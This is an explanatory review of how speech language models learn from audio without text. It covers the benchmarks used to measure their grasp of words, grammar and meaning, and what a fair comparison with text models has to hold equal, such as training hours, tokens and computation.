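# Language understanding in speech models trained without text, and how to compare it fairly with text models

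## How models learn from untranscribed speech, and how their knowledge of language is measured

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. A network that does this well over enough text picks up a good deal of grammar, word meaning and general knowledge. Since about 2020, researchers have tried the same approach on sound. They give a network thousands of hours of recorded speech, without transcripts or labels, and train it to predict some parts of the recording from others.

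Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues (2022), in *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio*, pointed to children as proof that learning a language does not require text, since children talk several years before they read. They also had a practical reason to work without text, because most of the world's languages lack a large body of written material, and some, such as Swiss German and Igbo, have no widely used standard spelling.

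Researchers disagree about what such a network learns. It may learn that "dogs eat meat" is grammatical English and "dogs eats meat" is not, that cats sleep on mats and boats do not, and how a story is likely to end. Or it may learn mostly which sounds tend to follow which, and so represent words only as sound patterns.

### Training a speech encoder by hiding parts of the recording

Text arrives as a sequence of symbols from a known list. Speech is a continuous wave with no list of symbols and no marked boundaries between one sound and the next. The usual first step is therefore a speech encoder, a network that turns sound into vectors (lists of numbers), typically one vector for every 20 milliseconds. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, trained theirs like this:

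1. A stack of filters slides along the raw waveform and outputs a vector about every 20 milliseconds, each covering 25 milliseconds of sound.
2. The training procedure hides about 49% of these vectors, in stretches that last 299 milliseconds on average, and puts the same placeholder in every gap.
3. A transformer, a network in which every position can draw on every other position, reads the sequence with its gaps and outputs a context vector for each position.
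4. A separate module, which does see the hidden sound, gives it a discrete code by picking one entry from each of two learned tables. Each table has 320 entries, so there are 102,400 possible codes.
5. At each hidden position the network has to tell the true code from 100 decoys, which are codes from other hidden positions in the same recording.

The quantity that training pushes down is

$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde q)/\kappa)}$$

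where $c_t$ is the context vector at hidden position $t$, $q_t$ is the true code, the sum runs over the true code and its decoys, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) and $\kappa$ is a constant, here 0.1. The loss is small when the context vector points towards the true code and away from the decoys. A second term rewards the network for using all the table entries about equally often, which keeps it from settling on a handful of codes.

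The decoys come from the same recording, so they share its voice, microphone and room, and those features do little to identify the right answer. The encoder needs to work out which sound belongs in the gap. At 120 words a minute, a word lasts about half a second, so an average gap hides a little more than half a word. The sounds on either side are often enough to fill it, but sometimes the encoder has to identify the word, and occasionally it needs the rest of the sentence. How much grammar and meaning it learns depends largely on how often those harder cases come up and whether solving them lowers the training loss enough.

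After training on 53,200 hours of untranscribed audiobooks, the larger wav2vec 2.0 model needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 recordings) to reach a word error rate of 4.8% on clean recordings. This is good evidence that its vectors represent the sounds of English in a form that is very easy to use. It is only weak evidence that the model learned grammar, because the transcription system also used a separate language model trained on text to choose among candidate transcripts.

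*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) also hid stretches of the audio, but it didn't use decoys. Hsu and colleagues first took standard acoustic measurements of every 20-millisecond frame and sorted the frames into 100 groups with k-means, an algorithm that divides vectors into a fixed number of clusters by nearness. They used each frame's cluster number as its label and trained the network to predict the labels of hidden frames, in stretches of at least 200 milliseconds. These first labels are crude, but Hsu and colleagues argue that consistency matters more than correctness, because the network can learn the order in which sounds occur if similar sounds reliably get the same label. They then clustered the vectors from the network's sixth layer into 500 groups, which gave better labels, and trained again on those.

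HuBERT's loss includes only hidden frames. If it included only visible frames, the network could do well by imitating the clustering algorithm. Hsu and colleagues say that predicting hidden frames forces the network to learn both the acoustics of speech and its long-range structure, in effect combining an acoustic model and a language model. The objective alone does not establish this, because it rewards any regularity that helps fill in a fifth of a second of sound, and grammar is only one of several that might help.

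Later encoders mostly vary the source of the labels. In *SpidR* (Poli, Luthra and colleagues, 2025), the labels come from a "teacher", a copy of the network whose weights are a slow-moving average of those of the network being trained, the "student". The teacher processes the whole recording, and the student has to predict the teacher's codes at the hidden positions. SpidR needs one training run where HuBERT needs several, and takes a day on 16 graphics processors instead of a week. *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea in SpidR 2.0, which learns a usable set of codes at each of eight layers and so needs no separate clustering step.

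### From an encoder to a language model

An encoder turns sound into vectors, but it does not continue a sentence or directly give the probability of one. Lakhotia and colleagues built a language model on top of encoders, using a pipeline that most later work broadly follows.

Lakhotia and colleagues ran speech through an existing encoder (they compared three, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT) and clustered the resulting vectors into 50, 100 or 200 groups. This turned each 20-millisecond frame into a number, called a speech unit, and each recording into a string of numbers, which they call "pseudo-text". Next they removed immediate repeats, so that 10 11 11 11 21 32 32 32 21 became 10 11 21 32 21. They found that this improved results, probably because it lets a model with a limited span of attention cover more speech. Then they trained a transformer on 6,000 hours of audiobooks in this form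 to predict the next unit from the ones before it, as a text model predicts the next word piece. Finally, a neural network called a vocoder turned the model's output units into audio.

No one ever gives the models words, spellings or word boundaries. The early systems still produced speech that sounded like English, with recognisable words and phrases that stayed coherent for a second or two. One sample, transcribed automatically, begins "but it is attendant from the people to defend himself".

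Clustering limits what the language model can learn, because the model cannot learn from distinctions that the units fail to record, however much speech it is trained on. Higuchi and colleagues address this by feeding their language model six parallel streams of units from six layers of the encoder, arguing that shallower and deeper layers keep different kinds of information. The encoder and the language model are trained in separate stages, with different objectives and often on different recordings. If a speech-only model fails a grammar test, the encoder may have lost the relevant sound (the *s* of "eats", say) or the language model may never have learned the rule.

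### Which models count as having learned without text

People use terms like "speech language model" and "spoken language model" for several kinds of system, so those who argue about what can be learned from sound alone are sometimes talking about different ones.

- A speech encoder learns from untranscribed audio and outputs vectors. wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM (a relative of HuBERT with extra training for robustness to acoustic and speaker variation) and SpidR are encoders.
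- A speech-only language model learns to predict the next piece of speech. It has had no text in its training data and has no starting weights from a text model.
- A text-initialised speech model also trains on speech, but its weights come from a text language model.
- A speech-text model trains on both speech and text.

Only speech encoders and speech-only language models can show what a network learns without text. Text-initialised models can be mistaken for them. *Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for building these models, TWIST. It takes a text model such as LLaMA, replaces its vocabulary of word pieces with speech units, and replaces the matching table of vectors with a new, randomly initialised one. Training then continues on speech alone, starting from the text model's remaining weights. The finished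 model takes in and produces speech, but any grammar it shows may have come from its earlier training on text.

*On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists TWIST as a "pure speech" model alongside the pipeline of Lakhotia and colleagues. The grouping makes sense for what the models do at run time, but studying learning without text requires separating models trained on speech alone from those that, like TWIST, start from text-model weights. Higuchi and colleagues make this separation in their comparison, which includes three versions of the dialogue system Moshi: one trained on speech alone, one started from text-model weights and trained on speech, and one started from text-model weights and trained on text as well as speech. The survey also describes "speech-aware" text models, which connect a speech encoder to a finished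 text model so that it can answer questions about recordings. These get most of their command of language from text, so they are not evidence for or against learning language without it.

### How a model "chooses" between two recordings

A speech-only language model has had no training in following instructions, so there is little point in asking it which of two sentences is correct. Researchers use the one thing it does compute, the probability of the next unit. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole recording made of units $q_1, \dots, q_U$ is

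$$p(q_1, \dots, q_U) = \prod_{u=1}^{U} p(q_u \mid q_1, \dots, q_{u-1}).$$

As an invented example, suppose "brick" and "blick" each become four units. The model gives the units of "brick" the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.04. It gives the units of "blick" 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.01 because the second unit is less probable. "Brick" has the higher score, so it counts as the model's choice. In practice, researchers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities over the units so that longer recordings do not score lower just because of their length, though the exact rule varies between studies. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the right item gets the higher score, and guessing gives 50%.

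Most of the tests use minimal pairs, two items that differ in one respect, partly because perplexity, the standard measure for text models, does not carry over to speech. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token on average, so it depends on what the tokens are. Choosing among 50 units is easier than choosing among 500. Comparing two recordings within one model removes that problem, since both pass through the same encoder and the same set of units. However, the probability a model gives a recording reflects everything the units record, including quirks of the synthetic voices that read nearly all the test items. Higuchi and colleagues concede that speech synthesis may introduce errors that then look like failures of the language model.

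### Syntax, semantics, inference, and the tests for each

Syntax is the set of rules for combining words into sentences, such as the rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb. Semantics is meaning, including which words mean nearly the same thing and which make sense together. Inference is working out what follows, or probably follows, from what someone has said. All three require a lexicon, a stock of known words.

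The story tests use five-sentence stories and vary only the last sentence. An invented one will do as an illustration: "Maya's bicycle had a flat tyre two days before a race. She took it to a repair shop. The mechanic patched the tyre. She paid him and rode home." With that story in place, one item from each test looks like this:

| Test | Right item | Wrong item | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| sWUGGY | brick | blick | lexicon |
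| sBLIMP | dogs eat meat | dogs eats meat | syntax |
| Topic StoryCloze (tSC) | "She finished the race in third place." | "The soup needed more salt." | semantics, at the level of topic |
| Spoken StoryCloze (sSC) | "She finished the race in third place." | "She missed the race because nobody would fix her tyre." | inference |
| LongTail-Swap: WordSwap | The cat is sleeping on the mat. | The boat is sleeping on the mat. | semantics |
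| LongTail-Swap: InflectionSwap | He couldn't sleep last night. | He couldn't sleeping last night. | word forms and syntax |
| LongTail-Swap: AgreementSwap | The strategist analyzes. | The strategists analyzes. | syntax |

Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2020) created sWUGGY and sBLIMP in *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021*. For sWUGGY, they generated invented words that match the real ones in syllable structure, and balanced how common the sounds and pairs of sounds are. Otherwise a model could score well by detecting odd consonant clusters in the invented words, without having learned any words. One part of the test uses real words from LibriSpeech, a standard audiobook corpus, and the other uses real words that never occur there. Some studies report only the first part and others report the average of both, and the difference is large. The biggest TWIST model scores 84.1% on the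 first part and 74.5% overall.

The sentence pairs in sBLIMP come from a hand-written grammar that generates 63 types of contrast, such as "the boy can't help himself" against "the boy can't help herself". The test set has 63,000 pairs. A model could get a good score from word frequency alone, since "eat" may be more common than "eats". Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not rule it out, by sampling the pairs to balance the scores of a model that only counts short runs of words.

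The TWIST paper introduced two story tests, tSC and sSC. In tSC, the wrong ending comes from a different story, so a model can succeed by noticing the change of topic. In sSC, the wrong ending stays on topic but conflicts with the story in cause, time or logic. Researchers treat both as tests of semantics, but only sSC seems to need inference. Human raters preferred the right ending 90.2% of the time on tSC and 79.9% on sSC, so 100% is not a realistic ceiling for either.

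Small differences in accuracy on these tests mean little. About 95% of the time, a model that guesses on the 1,871 stories in the spoken test set will score between about 47.7% and 52.3%. Higuchi and colleagues found that when each story has a single wrong ending, tSC accuracy also varies substantially between copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. For their development set, they drew ten wrong endings per story to get a steadier figure.

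Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) designed *LongTail-Swap*, a newer and stricter benchmark, to test how well a text model handles words that appear only a few times in its training text. They count the nouns and verbs in that text, sort them by frequency from one occurrence to more than 512, and have a large language model write a sentence for each. Then they pair the sentences and swap the target words. For example, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". The model should find each original sentence more probable than its swapped version. A model that merely finds "cat" more probable than "boat" everywhere gets the first comparison right and the second wrong, so it scores at chance.

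A rare word might appear in training with too little context to make its meaning clear. To rule this out, Algayres and colleagues replaced the word with "blick", showed the large language model one training sentence containing it, and had the model pick which new sentence used "blick" correctly. They kept a set of four sentences only if the model solved all four versions of this puzzle. Higuchi and colleagues later built a spoken edition from the transcripts of 600, 6,000 and 60,000 hours of audiobooks, using a single synthetic voice. Each training size has its own items, so a rise in score from one size to the next is an imperfect measure of progress.

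### Reading an encoder's vectors with a probe

Encoders need a different test because they output vectors and don't directly give the probability of a sentence. Researchers commonly train a probe, a small classifier or linear map, on a frozen model's vectors to see what information it can extract from them. Lakhotia and colleagues used probes to decide which layer of wav2vec 2.0 to cluster. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's vectors for ten hours of speech to predict the phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language, like the *b* and *p* in "bat" and "pat"), and chose layer 14, which had the lowest error.

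A successful probe shows that a simple map can extract the information from the vectors, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also learn the distinction from its own training labels, which is one reason to keep it small.

Researchers can test a model without extra training by comparing distances between its vectors. For example, they can measure whether the vectors for two recordings of "bat" are closer together than those for a recording of "bat" and one of "bet". The 2020 benchmark's sSIMI test applies the same idea to meaning. It measures how well the distances between a model's vectors correspond to people's similarity ratings, such as 8.63 out of 10 for "abduct" and "kidnap" and 0.5 for "abduct" and "tap".

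### Two uses of the word "semantic"

In linguistics, "semantic" refers to meaning. Speech engineers often use the word for units like HuBERT's, a usage that goes back to *AudioLM* (2022). The paper describes a system that generates audio from "acoustic tokens", which carry the speaker's voice and the recording conditions, and "semantic tokens", which carry the linguistic content. *AudioLM* supported the second label by showing that speech regenerated from a recording's semantic tokens, with new acoustic tokens, gave nearly the same transcript as the original. This shows that the tokens preserve which words the speaker said, as a phonetic transcription does, but not that they represent what the words mean.

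Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, object to the label "semantic" for this reason. They call a representation semantic if it places "big" near "large", and phonetic if it places "accept" near "except". They tested four speech codecs, which compress speech into discrete codes, and found that all four keep much more phonetic than semantic information. Arora and colleagues call HuBERT-type units "phonetic tokens". Poli and colleagues consider even that name too generous, because the units match sounds as altered by neighbouring sounds more closely than they match phonemes.

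One of the four codecs, Mimi, is part of Moshi. Mimi's designers reserved its first layer of codes for "semantic" content by training that layer to imitate WavLM. Shi and colleagues compared the codes with magnetic resonance films of speakers' vocal tracts and found that this training had mostly added information about how the mouth and throat were moving.

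## Four answers that researchers give, and where they part

Most researchers agree that a speech-only language model usually scores below a text model of the same size trained on the same amount of language, but they disagree about why and whether it matters. Some attribute the gap to inefficiency that better engineering will remove. Others think that closing it with sound alone would cost more than anyone can spend. Several groups that study the internals of speech encoders conclude that these networks learn mostly how words sound. Some linguists reply that the networks learn real linguistic structure and that text models are the wrong comparison.

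### Speech models learn what text models learn, but less efficiently

Lakhotia and colleagues set out this view in a paper that first appeared in 2021, and Higuchi and colleagues defended it most recently, in November 2026. The cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux is an author of both papers. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Young children learn a language without text. Lakhotia and colleagues call this a "proof of principle", and Higuchi and colleagues describe finding linguistic structure in raw sound as "a problem human learners demonstrably solve".
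2. Text models pick up much of grammar and meaning by predicting what comes next, and speech-only models train on the same task.
3. Speech-only models lag because of particular design choices, which researchers can change.

If all three hold, better units and more speech should bring speech-only models close to text models.

Higuchi and colleagues blame the gap with text models on two design choices, using units that record linguistic distinctions poorly and turning speech into a single stream of units, as if it were text. Other researchers had tried longer units, about the size of a syllable or a word. These help on tests of sentence meaning but can blur the difference between similar sounds and similar words. Because any single unit size is therefore a compromise, Higuchi and colleagues use six parallel streams. They support this choice with the finding that units from shallower layers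 of their encoder did best on the word and grammar tests, while units from deeper layers did best on tSC. They say they have narrowed the gap but not closed it, and they concede that large gaps remain on LongTail-Swap.

Children do not learn from recordings alone, which weakens the argument from children. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe a toddler with a new toy, who may handle it at random, copy another child or follow a parent's spoken instructions. They class HuBERT, text models and the language model of Lakhotia and colleagues as systems that learn only by observing. They say such systems have trouble connecting what they learn to real-world behaviour and telling causes from correlations. Their table of example learning problems lists language alone as the input for learning syntax, but language and vision for learning what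 words and sentences mean. The table does not rule out learning meaning from sound alone, but Dupoux's own examples support the argument from children better for grammar than for meaning.

Räsänen (2026) is more encouraging. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* reviews models of how infants learn and reports that a shared set of learning principles, without strong built-in assumptions about language, can explain many features of early language development. But some of these models learn from images as well as sound.

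Missing vision and action cannot fully explain the gap, though, because text models do not see or act either. A better argument that language can be learned from speech does not rely on children. Apart from spelling and punctuation, a transcript contains almost nothing that the recording lacks, so whatever a text model can learn from the transcripts is also there to learn in the audio. This shows that the information is available, but not how much speech a network needs to find it. Children learn from far less speech than the largest models train on, but they may learn very differently, so they do not show how much a network needs either.

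### Speech alone will not get there at any practical budget

*Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, an Apple study by Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026), is mainly concerned with the resources that scaling requires. It concludes that with current computing budgets and the speech data available, "further scaling of SLMs [spoken language models] is impractical" unless researchers find a new representation of speech or a new way of modelling it, or turn to speech-text models.

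Some researchers suspected that turning continuous sound into discrete units was the bottleneck, so they built a model that doesn't use units. It learns to turn random noise into speech, step by step, and works directly on measurements of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band. If discrete units were the main obstacle, this model should have improved faster with scale than earlier ones, but it improved in much the same way.

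Ramapuram and colleagues also argue against other ways of solving the problem. One is to use more computing power. They fitted curves to the model's results at different amounts of computing power and extrapolated. For two automatic ratings of the content of the generated speech, the curves levelled off below the ratings of real recordings. They then trained a much larger model, on more speech than Higuchi and colleagues used for any of theirs. It produced expressive conversations in several languages and with several speakers, but could not stay coherent for long. Another is the further training that developers use to refine a finished model. Ramapuram and colleagues say there is no evidence that such training can supply basic coherence that the base model lacks.

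The researchers themselves acknowledge that their extrapolation assumes they chose the right kind of curve. They also say that an influential earlier estimate of how much computation speech-only models need may be too high, because the study behind it kept the same training settings at every scale.

Ramapuram and colleagues' largest model was not purely speech-only, because it took its context from a frozen copy of Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on recordings paired with transcripts. With this indirect help from text, the model did better than the limit that the fitted curve had predicted for the basic design. Ramapuram and colleagues conclude that the limit depends on the representation and the model and is not a fundamental property of speech. But even with that help, the model still failed on long-range coherence.

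Second, they tracked progress in language mainly by comparing how often short runs of phonemes, up to five long, occur in generated and real speech. A model can do well on this measure without much grammar. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) found that speech-only models lagged well behind speech-text models when a text model judged what they said, but only slightly on the frequencies of short phone sequences. The phoneme curves are therefore at best indirect evidence about the gap in grammar and meaning, and the failure of coherence is more relevant.

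*Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) reaches the same practical conclusion. Its reason for adding text during training is the limited performance of "pure" speech models on tasks with linguistic content. It counts TWIST, which is initialised from a text model, as a pure speech model, so its claim covers text-initialised models as well as speech-only ones.

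### What speech models learn is mostly the sound and form of words

Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) state this view most directly in their title, *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*. They compared pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", with pairs that mean nearly the same, such as "dog" and "puppy". At every layer of every encoder they tested, the vectors for the similar-sounding words were closer together.

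This seems to clash with the very high scores that speech encoders get on some tests of understanding, such as identifying what a spoken command asks a device to do. Choi and colleagues responded by comparing the encoders with a deliberately crude classifier. It was given only how often each word occurred in a command, with no information about what the words mean, and it matched or beat the speech encoders almost every time. So a system can do well on such a test by recognising words and learning from the labelled examples which words go with which command.

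By the same reasoning, many probing results that seem to show meaning may be by-products of form. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, explain this with terms from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. When someone says "cat", the sequence of sounds is the signifier, and the furry four-legged animal is the signified. The sounds nearly always identify the word, and the word is enough to predict its other properties, such as being a noun. So a probe may recover "noun" or "animal" from vectors that represent only the sounds, because it learned in its own training which sounds go with which properties.

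In *From Words to Waves*, Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues (2025) grouped the vectors inside HuBERT and inside BERT, a text model, and checked which groups matched categories from linguistics. They concluded that speech models devote less of their capacity to grammatical and semantic categories than text models do. One group in HuBERT, for example, contained names beginning with the same sound. They speculate that having to represent pronunciation, intonation and differences between speakers leaves a speech model less room for everything else.

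The claim "more phonetic than semantic" is easy to overstate. It is a comparison, so it leaves room for a fair amount of meaning, and Choi and colleagues found that synonyms were closer together than random pairs of words. Huo and Dunbar also object to the method, because a distance computed over all the dimensions of a vector can miss information held in only a few of them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, noting that information may be present even when distances do not show it.

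It is also unclear how far the finding carries over from encoders to speech-only language models. Choi and colleagues argue that it matters there because the units are produced by clustering, which depends on these distances. That may be right, but a language model could still learn meaning from units that record only sound. The spellings of "big" and "large" don't show that the words mean nearly the same thing either, and a text model learns this from the contexts in which they appear. To extend the argument to language models, one would have to show that they fail to do the same with units.

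### Real structure emerges from sound, and text models are the wrong yardstick

De Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema (2025) wrote *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models* in reply to an article that urged linguists to take text models seriously. They agree that neural networks can teach linguists something, but think text models are the wrong ones to use.

Their first point is that written text is already divided into words and letters, whereas listeners have to divide the stream of sound themselves. Text also leaves out intonation, which in speech usually shows whether "Do you like coffee or tea?" is a yes-or-no question or a request to choose. But English spelling distinguishes "sun" from "son", which sound the same. So text models solve "fundamentally different problems" from the ones human speakers and listeners solve. Adding speech input and output to a text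 model does not fix this, because the structure of languages mostly reflects speech (or signing) and not writing.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues also conclude that linguistic structure can emerge from sound. Earlier neural models of language often had categories such as phonemes and words built in. Speech encoders start without them, yet studies have found phonemes, words, tone and patterns of word formation in their vectors. The encoders have also done well at telling real words from invented ones and natural pauses from unnatural ones.

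They do not discuss benchmark scores, but their argument clearly applies to them. The items in sBLIMP and the story tests all started out as text, so these tests measure what survives in writing. No item depends on hearing, for example, whether someone was asking a question. A speech-only model could have learned a good deal that these tests don't measure.

That helps explain why a low score may understate what a speech model has learned, but it does not account for every failure. "Dogs eats meat" is as wrong in speech as in print, and an English speaker who cannot read will notice the error. If a speech-only model does not give it a lower probability than "dogs eat meat", the model is missing part of the spoken language.

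### Which of these views can be true together

Higuchi and colleagues agree with Ramapuram and colleagues more than the two groups' conclusions suggest. Neither group thinks that speech lacks the information, and both expect the representation of speech to matter a lot. Ramapuram and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that scaling was impractical unless a new representation emerged, and seven months later Higuchi and colleagues offered one. The groups disagree about whether anyone could obtain the amount of speech and computation still needed after such improvements.

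The groups also measure success differently. Ramapuram and colleagues estimate from tests of words, grammar and meaning that current speech-only models have roughly the language ability of a three- or four-year-old, which they consider a long way behind. Lakhotia and colleagues set out to replicate what toddlers achieve before they can read, so by that standard the same estimate would be fairly good. However, a three-year-old can also hold a conversation about the world, which these tests do not measure.

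Choi and colleagues and de Heer Kloots and colleagues both make claims about what the networks represent, and their views are also partly compatible. Almost all the structure that de Heer Kloots and colleagues cite concerns sounds, words and word formation. An encoder could represent all of that and still place "dog" nearer to "dig" than to "puppy". Ersoy and colleagues found evidence for both sides. HuBERT develops grammatical categories in its middle and upper layers, but later and more weakly than BERT does. The two sides still disagree about whether the structure goes beyond the form of words.

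Researchers disagree more sharply about text. Ramapuram and colleagues recommend adding it, among other remedies, while de Heer Kloots and colleagues regard it as the bottleneck. Much of this disagreement comes from different aims. It makes sense to use text when building a system that can hold a conversation, but researchers studying how people learn to understand speech may have good reason to avoid it.

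### The questions that divide them

- **Do speech models represent anything beyond the form of words?** Huo and Dunbar found that HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 still identify words after the removal of information about short runs of sounds. This counts against the idea that the encoders represent only local sound patterns. It does not establish whether they represent what kind of word it is.
- **Do they represent meaning?** This is a separate question, because a network could represent words and even grammar without it. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, could recover sentence meaning from speech encoders with a simple linear map, but much better for some languages than others. They also found it tangled up with acoustic detail, which inflated the results on recordings with a single speaker per language. How much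 of this is a by-product of word form is the crux for Choi and colleagues.
- **Does a speech-only model behave like a text model trained on the same material?** If the two get the same items right and wrong, the claim that they learn the same things looks strong. If the speech model does well on words and badly on stories, that fits the view that it learns mostly form. This is also where it matters most whether the test items are fair to speech.
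- **Does the gap shrink with scale?** Suppose, as an invented example, that a speech-only model always needs a hundred times as much data as the text model it is trying to match. Then the problem is a large but fixed surcharge, and better units could reduce it. If the multiple itself grows as the models get better, each further step costs disproportionately more, and the pessimism of Ramapuram and colleagues becomes much harder to resist.
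- **What causes the gap?** Higuchi and colleagues blame the units and the single stream. Ramapuram and colleagues point to how thinly speech spreads its information, how much voices and recordings vary, and the lack of a spoken equivalent of Wikipedia. Ersoy and colleagues suspect that representing sound uses up capacity, and the argument of de Heer Kloots and colleagues suggests that part of the gap may lie in the tests. These causes could all be at work at once, but they call for different remedies: better units would do nothing about a shortage of informative recordings, and a larger model would not make a written test fairer to speech.

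## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

All four answers depend partly on comparisons with text models, but a speech model and a text model can score differently for many reasons besides the medium. One model may have trained on more language, on different topics or with more computation. The test may depend on information found only in text or only in speech. Some of these problems lower the speech model's score and others raise it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

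### Hours, words, tokens and computation

Researchers often say that two models trained on "the same amount of data", but the amount depends on what they count. Higuchi and colleagues trained speech-only models on up to 60,000 hours of audiobooks and matched text controls on transcripts of the same recordings. They measured about 4.45 text tokens for each second of audio. Since 60,000 hours is 216 million seconds, the transcripts come to about 0.96 billion tokens. The same audio gives several times as many items to a speech model, and how many depends on the design:

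| What the model reads | Items per second | Items in 60,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 4.45 | 0.96 billion |
| One stream of speech units, repeats removed | about 15 | 3.3 billion |
| Six parallel streams (GSLM2) | about 37 positions | 7.9 billion positions, with six units at each |
| Speech units, repeats kept | 50 | 10.8 billion |
| Frames of a frequency-band representation | 80 | 17.3 billion |

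The second row uses the average unit length of 66 milliseconds in the encoder layer that Higuchi and colleagues chose for their single-stream model. The third uses their finding that dropping the positions where no stream changes shortens the sequence by a factor of 1.36. The last row shows the input that Ramapuram and colleagues used instead of units.

Matching training data by token count strongly favours the text model. A billion text tokens correspond to about 62,000 hours of speech, but a billion single-stream units cover only about 18,000 hours, so the speech model would be trained on less than a third as much language. Text tokens also vary in length. Higuchi and colleagues used a small vocabulary of 4,096 pieces, which splits words more finely than a large one. Matching by hours or words is safer, although words per hour vary with speaking rate.

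Matching by hours gives both models the same language but leaves the computation very unequal. With 60,000 hours and about 1.2 billion parameters each, the text model took 3.88 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to train, the single-stream speech model took 7.72 × 10²⁰, and GSLM2 took 2.39 × 10²¹, about six times as many as the text model. The ratio between GSLM2 and the text model is about 44 at 600 hours and about 5 at 6 million hours. GSLM2 takes more computation mainly because its sequences are longer. The ratio at 60,000 hours would be larger if both models had gone through their data equally often. Going by the step counts and batch sizes that Higuchi and colleagues list, the text model went through its transcripts about 51 times and GSLM2 went through its recordings about 25 times.

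It isn't obvious which model this favours. GSLM2 got more computation, but a text model that has already gone over the same transcripts 51 times might not gain from more. At 6,000 hours, Higuchi and colleagues enlarged the batches of a single-stream speech model until its training took as much computation as GSLM2's, and its scores did not improve overall. So computation probably does not explain GSLM2's lead over other speech models. The same check on the text model would show whether more computation would improve its scores.

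Which quantity to match depends on the question. To find out what a network can learn from a given amount of speech, researchers should match the recordings and report the computation. To find out whether speech-only training is practical, they should match the computation or the cost and give each model the size that suits that budget. Ramapuram and colleagues found that the best split between parameters and training data shifts as computation grows, so giving both models the same number of parameters can favor one of them. In the 60,000-hour comparison, the text model has about 0.8 tokens per parameter and the single-stream speech model has about 2.7 units per parameter.

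A model's context window, the stretch of input it can draw on at once, raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A window of 2,048 items holds about seven and a half minutes of language as text tokens, but only a little over two minutes as single-stream units. This difference could affect scores on tests that depend on earlier sentences. In preliminary experiments, Higuchi and colleagues found that text models needed training passages of several sentences to do well on tests such as the story tests, so they chose longer transcript segments. The two models should therefore get the same recordings, cut into passages of about the same length.

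### The same topics in the same kind of recording

Most text models train largely on web pages, while many speech models train on audiobooks or conversations, so comparing them mixes the effect of the medium with the effect of the subject matter.

*Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* measured this with three training sets of roughly 10,000 hours each: speech collected from the internet, audiobooks, and web-page sentences read aloud by a speech synthesiser. For each set, the researchers trained one model on the text alone and another on the audio alone. They gave the models about the first three seconds of a recording to continue. A speech recogniser transcribed the spoken continuations, and a separate text model then scored all the continuations by perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable.

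The models trained on audiobooks scored 161 for speech and 36 for text on audiobook prompts, a ratio of about 4.4. The ratio was 6.2 for internet speech and 7.3 for web text. The researchers suggest that web text contains more names of people and places, which are hard to learn from sound. All the models, including the audio-only ones, started from the weights of one text model, so the ratios may not carry over to speech-only language models.

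The topic of the training data alone can also change a text model's score a lot. On the same web-text prompts, the text-only model trained on web text scored 31 and the one trained on audiobook transcripts scored 59. If a speech model trained on audiobooks were compared with a text model trained on web pages, some of the apparent gap would come from the difference in training material.

Training the text model on transcripts of the speech model's recordings matches the topics but not the recording quality. Noise, echo and unfamiliar accents make the speech model's task harder, but a good transcript leaves them out. When Higuchi and colleagues replaced 6,000 hours of audiobooks with 6,000 hours of European Parliament recordings, the text model's lead over GSLM2 on sWUGGY grew from 3.2 to 11.4 points, which they attribute to the rougher recordings. Poor recording quality is a real disadvantage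 of learning from sound, but a study of whether a network can learn words from speech at all should use clean recordings first.

### Contrasts that only a reader or only a listener can notice

In French, "aurais" (as in "I would have") and "aurait" (as in "he or she would have") sound the same. When a grammar test pairs them, a text model can tell them apart by their spelling, but a speech model can only guess. If a fifth of the pairs in a test were like this, even a perfect listener would average 90%. This bias always favours the text model, and it is worse in languages such as French, where many written endings are silent.

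The remedy is to remove such pairs, as Higuchi and colleagues did for their French and German versions of sBLIMP. They had a large language model act as a phonetics expert and flag the contrasts that a listener could not hear, and native speakers among them checked a sample of 50 pairs in each language. This left 1,464 French and 2,249 German pairs. The text model still led GSLM2 by more than 25 points on the French pairs, so inaudible endings do not explain that gap unless the filter missed a great many of them.

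The written form of language also helps a text model during training. It provides word boundaries and distinct spellings, as de Heer Kloots and colleagues point out, and its commas and full stops mark phrases and sentences. The audiobook transcripts that Higuchi and colleagues used keep their punctuation and capitals. A text control trained on phonetic spelling without spaces would show how much of a text model's advantage comes from these cues.

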